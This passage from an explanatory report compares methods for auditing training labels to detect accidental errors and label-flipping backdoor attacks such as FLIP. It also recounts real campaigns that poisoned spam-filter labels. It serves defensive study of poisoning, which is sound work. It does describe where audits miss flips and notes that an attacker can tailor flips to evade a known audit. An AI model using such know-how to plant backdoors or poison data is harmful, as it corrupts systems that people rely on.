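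Real estimates are less accurate, and this example leaves little room for error. At a flip rate of 60%, the class 1 probability at +1 is 0.396, just above the threshold of 0.392, so slightly underestimating that probability would make the method miss almost every flip.

Northcutt and colleagues also assume that the chance of a label error depends only on the true class. Their example is that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. An attack on one subgroup, such as the trucks from one intersection, breaks this assumption, and the models learn the wrong labels from the other parts of the training set.

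### The label-swap audit

In November 2026, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, proposed a way to audit labels with a model that has already fitted them. It uses the gradient of each example's loss, which is the example's pull on the model's weights. The audit has five steps:

1. For each training example, calculate the gradient for a chosen set of weights in the network's last four blocks of layers.
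2. Drop the plus and minus signs and divide by the total, so that the numbers add up to 1. The result, which Li and colleagues call the gradient allocation, gives the share of the pull on each weight.
3. Average the allocations of all the examples with the same recorded label, leaving out the example under test.
4. Find the other class whose average is most similar to the example's allocation, and recalculate the allocation as if the example had that label.
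5. For each of the two labels, measure how much better the allocation matches that label's class than any other class. Flag the example if the new label fits better than the recorded one.

The share of examples that the audit flags is its estimate of the error rate. It needs no correct labels and no further training.

Dividing by the total matters because the gradient shrinks as the model fits a label. In logistic regression, the gradient for the weights is (p − y)x. Suppose an input has features 2, 1 and 1, and its wrong label initially contradicts the model, so that p − y is 0.982. The gradient is then (1.964, 0.982, 0.982). Once the model has fitted the label, p − y falls to 0.018 and the gradient shrinks to (0.036, 0.018, 0.018). The allocation is 50%, 25% and 25% in both cases.

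Li and colleagues prove that the same cancellation works for any number of classes. If p_y is the probability that the model gives to label y, the gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇φ

Here φ is the score for y minus a weighted average of the other classes' scores, with the weights held fixed, and ∇φ is its gradient. As the model fits the label, 1 − p_y approaches zero, which would also shrink the loss and the length of its gradient. Dividing by the total removes the factor 1 − p_y.

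The allocation that remains depends on both the input and the label. For a cat labelled "dog", the network's internal activity still reflects a cat, but the error signal comes from the label "dog", so the allocation resembles neither that of correctly labelled cats nor that of correctly labelled dogs. Relabelling the image "cat" makes the activity and the error signal match. With only two classes, changing the label reverses the gradient's signs but leaves the allocation the same, so the audit can only check which class average the allocation is closer to.

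The proof covers the cancellation, but it doesn't guarantee that the remaining pattern will reveal the true class. Training also changes the features, which can alter that pattern. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the earlier blocks retain more of the pattern. The experiments measure detection by AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On one set of human labels, the audit scored 0.965 with four blocks and 0.919 with only the last. Without the division by the total, it scored 0.784.

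### What the audit finds and misses

Li and colleagues trained image networks for 40 epochs, by which time the networks had fitted almost all their wrong labels. The table shows estimates of the error rate on CIFAR-10 for one of these networks, a small vision transformer, averaged over five runs. "Contradicted" is the share of labels that differ from the model's own predictions. Confident learning used separate models trained for ten epochs.

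| Labels | True error rate | Contradicted, epoch 2 | Contradicted, epoch 40 | Neighbour vote, epoch 40 | Label-swap audit, epoch 40 | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Human, combined from several people | 8.3% | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Human, one person per image | 16.5% | 17.7% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Symmetric flips | 20.3% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 8.8% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
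| Human, noisiest set | 39.4% | 39.5% | 0.6% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| Symmetric flips | 58.4% | 61.0% | 1.9% | 25.0% | 54.8% | 54.9% |

When 8% to 58% of the training labels were wrong, the fully trained model's predictions differed from 0% to 1.9% of all its training labels. The label-swap audit's estimates were 54% to 96% of the true error rate. The neighbour vote did poorly because it used features from the same model, and training had moved many mislabelled images towards the classes they were labelled as.

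The model's own predictions gave a much better estimate of the error rate at the second epoch. The estimate was nearly correct because the model, like the MNIST network described earlier, had not yet memorised the individual wrong labels. A developer who saves an early copy of the model may therefore not need a more elaborate method. But an early copy's predictions may also contradict correct labels that it hasn't learned yet. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model's predictions contradicted 8.8% of labels after two epochs even though all the labels were correct.

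The label-swap audit's estimate is usually too low because it misses more errors than it adds false alarms. If a share ρ of labels is wrong, the audit flags

ρ × recall / precision

Recall is the share of wrong labels that the audit flags, and precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. On the noisiest human labels, recall was about 72% and precision about 97%, so the audit's estimate of the share of wrong labels was 29%, when the true share was 39.4%.

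Li and colleagues compared confident learning with the label-swap audit on 11 sets of noisy image labels. Confident learning found more of the errors but raised more false alarms. Its estimates averaged 93% of the true error rate, with 85% precision, while the audit's averaged 74%, with 94% precision. The two methods' average AUROC scores, 0.969 and 0.958, did not differ significantly.

Confident learning took about 23 minutes to check all 50,000 training images because it trained four more models. The label-swap audit took 14 seconds but checked only 5,000 images. Its running time is proportional to the number of examples, so checking all 50,000 would take about 140 seconds. The audit is therefore roughly ten times faster than confident learning, not a hundred times faster as the paper reports.

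The audit does worst on errors between similar classes. On human labels for CIFAR-100, it caught 54% of errors between broad groups of classes, but only 28% of errors within a group, such as one kind of tree labelled as another. CIFAR-10H has labels from many people for each image. Li and colleagues picked one at random per image, and 5.2% of the labels they audited were wrong. The audit found 24% of these errors, while the reported figures imply that confident learning found about two-thirds.

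The label-swap audit overtook confident learning when Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in certain classes to one fixed, similar class. It scored 0.992 on CIFAR-10 and 0.935 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.919 and 0.691 for confident learning. This is encouraging because such concentrated errors are closer to a one-sided attack than symmetric flips are.

Most of these errors would also have lowered test accuracy visibly. The vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 98.4% with correct labels and between 48.1% and 94.6% with the noisy labels in the table. Only the CIFAR-10H errors left accuracy nearly flat, lowering it from 98.1% to 96.6%, and the audit missed three-quarters of those errors. Li and colleagues did not test the audit on an attack designed to preserve accuracy.

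The audit was also much weaker on text, with an average AUROC of 0.723. In one set of news articles, 37.4% of the labels were wrong, but with the language model RoBERTa, the audit flagged at most 1% of them. In one run on pairs of questions, it flagged 46.7% of labels when only 38.8% were wrong, although Li and colleagues describe its estimate as a lower bound on text too. The estimate on text may therefore be too high, and a low estimate is no reason to trust the labels.

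### Features that never saw the labels

*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* tests label audits on attacks that do preserve most of the accuracy. It examines the FLIP backdoor described earlier, in which 1,500 changed labels out of 50,000 cost about three points of accuracy. The study runs the same neighbour check on the same labels and changes only the source of the features. For the attack that makes a network classify dogs with the trigger as cats, the AUROC scores are as follows:

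| Source of the features | AUROC of the neighbour check |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, an image encoder that never saw the labels | 0.967 |
| The same network design trained on correct labels | 0.995 |

The third row is only a control, because a developer who already had the correct labels wouldn't need an audit. It shows that this kind of network produces very good features for finding label errors until it fits the wrong labels.

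DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and the study uses it without further training. Running all 50,000 images through it took about 8% as long as training the classifier once. Auditing with the poisoned network's features would require training that network first, then training again on the cleaned data.

The study also compares what different audits delete. SPECTRE, an earlier defence, looks within each class for examples with unusual features in the poisoned network. The study's own prototype audit uses DINOv2 features to check whether an image is closer to the average of another class than to that of its labelled class. To make the averages less sensitive to wrong labels, it leaves out the fifth of each class furthest from a first estimate. After each audit, the study deletes the suspicious examples and retrains the classifier. The results are averages of three runs.

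| Attack | Audit | Training data deleted | Test accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0% | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 20% | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype | 6% | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 20% | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype | 5% | 91.9% | 24.3% |

Both audits stopped the truck attack, but to catch 90% of the truck flips, the prototype audit had to delete only 69 correctly labelled images, while SPECTRE had to delete 8,555. Neither audit stopped the dog attack, probably because dogs look much more like cats than trucks look like deer. SPECTRE becomes roughly competitive on that attack if the developer specifies which class contains the flipped labels, but a developer wouldn't normally know this.

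### Why a better detection score can mislead

A higher AUROC did not always lead to a safer retrained model. On the dog attack, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and the prototype audit had 0.951. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, attack success was 67.3% after confident learning and 25.7% after the prototype audit.

AUROC measures the ranking of the whole dataset, but deletion removes only the highest-ranked examples. With 1,500 wrong labels and 48,500 correct ones, a false-alarm rate of a few percent can flag more correct labels than there are wrong ones. Even a cut-off that caught 90% of the wrong labels and only 5% of the correct ones would delete 1,350 wrong labels and 2,425 correct ones.

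The area under the precision-recall curve, which concentrates on the top of the ranking, correctly favoured the prototype audit over confident learning on all four pairs of classes in the study. But it did not always predict the better model. One version of the neighbour check scored higher than another on both detection measures, yet it left both attacks slightly more successful, at 11.4% compared with 8.6% for one attack and 56.9% compared with 53.6% for the other. These differences are small and may partly reflect variation between training runs, so the large gap between confident learning and the prototype audit is stronger evidence.

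All these results come from one dataset, one network design, one trigger and four pairs of classes. DINOv2's features are also well suited to CIFAR-10, since a nearest-neighbour classifier using them gets 96.3% of the images right. The study did not test whether they would work as well on chest X-rays or factory inspection images. An attacker who knows which audit a developer uses can also make the flips much harder for that audit to detect.

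### Errors in human-labelled datasets

Accidental labeling errors are common enough to make poisoned labels hard to identify. Li and colleagues list the following error rates for the datasets they used.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | One person per image, picked at random from many | 5.1% |
| CIFAR-10N | Several people's answers combined | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10N | One person per image | 17.2% |
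| Food-101N | Web pages | 18.4% |
| NoisyAG-News | People, noisiest set of labels | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-10N | People, noisiest set of labels | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | People | 40.2% |

Individual annotators' labels were wrong more than three times as often in CIFAR-10N as in CIFAR-10H, although both use the same ten classes. The error rate therefore depends on the collection method as well as on how hard the images are. The noisiest label sets combine annotators' mistakes by design, so they overstate the error rate a developer would normally get from the same people.

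Some apparent errors come from the choice of classes. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that ImageNet contains 645 images of missiles labelled "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so those labels are imprecise but not false.

An audit may find wrong labels without showing which ones are deliberate. If 9% of 50,000 labels were honest mistakes, they would outnumber FLIP's 1,500 flips by three to one. Breaking down the suspected errors by class can be more informative than counting them. In the truck attack, 1,297 of the flips were on trucks and 1,209 changed a label to "deer", so at least 1,006 trucks must have been labelled as deer. People rarely confuse the two, so that many errors would stand out. An excess of dogs labelled as cats would be easier to mistake for ordinary confusion.

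### Manipulated labels in deployed systems

Email providers have the best-documented cases of people manipulating training labels, because their users supply many of the labels. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reports that its training relied heavily on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". Even without an attack, these labels were unreliable because many users never reported anything. If fewer than half the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies could enter the training data as legitimate mail.

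Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users can contribute to the training data and comparing each new model with the previous one on the same mail.

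Microsoft alleged a similar scheme against Hotmail in a lawsuit, claiming that spammers opened millions of accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate (Scarrow, 2010, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*). Scarrow's account gives only the company's allegations and no court findings. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reports that Microsoft had sued the same defendant in 2003 and that he had agreed to pay $2 million in a settlement.

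Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and identified 1.1 million accounts that spammers may have taken over and used to vote "not spam". They looked for suspicious groups of accounts instead of judging each message separately. A provider can use this method only if it records who supplied each label.

Antivirus companies face a related problem when they copy one another's verdicts on files. The head of the Russian company Dr.Web told Krebs on Security (2015) that Dr.Web and its competitor Kaspersky had both run experiments to expose companies that copied verdicts without checking them. Reuters had earlier cited anonymous former employees who accused Kaspersky of tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files. Eugene Kaspersky, the company's chief executive, denied the accusation.

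These accounts show that people try to corrupt labels on a large scale, but none gives a model's accuracy before and after the manipulation, so we can't tell whether accuracy stayed flat. Scarrow says that Hotmail's filter continued to block spam from the alleged scheme, but gives no figures.

*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, compares quality measures with and without poisoning in a test of the company's own system. The system, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails for a second check. It learns from the headers of scanned messages and the spam filter's verdicts on them. The researchers added made-up headers that resembled one company's mail, all labelled "spam". In their first experiment, precision and recall hardly changed, but once the added examples exceeded 5% of the data, the model strongly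 favoured quarantining that company's real messages.

The result fits the pattern of flat scores and targeted harm, but it doesn't measure clean-test accuracy. The researchers added the same proportion of poisoned examples to the test data, so repeating the wrong verdicts counted as correct. They also added new examples instead of flipping existing labels.

Standard statistical tests did not solve the problem. With a lot of data, they found significant differences even between two models trained on clean samples, and with less data they often found none, because the sample might not include any of the targeted company's messages. The researchers then compared the full spread of the old and new models' scores on legitimate mail, using the normal variation between clean models as a baseline. This revealed most of the attacks but missed one that would affect only messages dated a year later.
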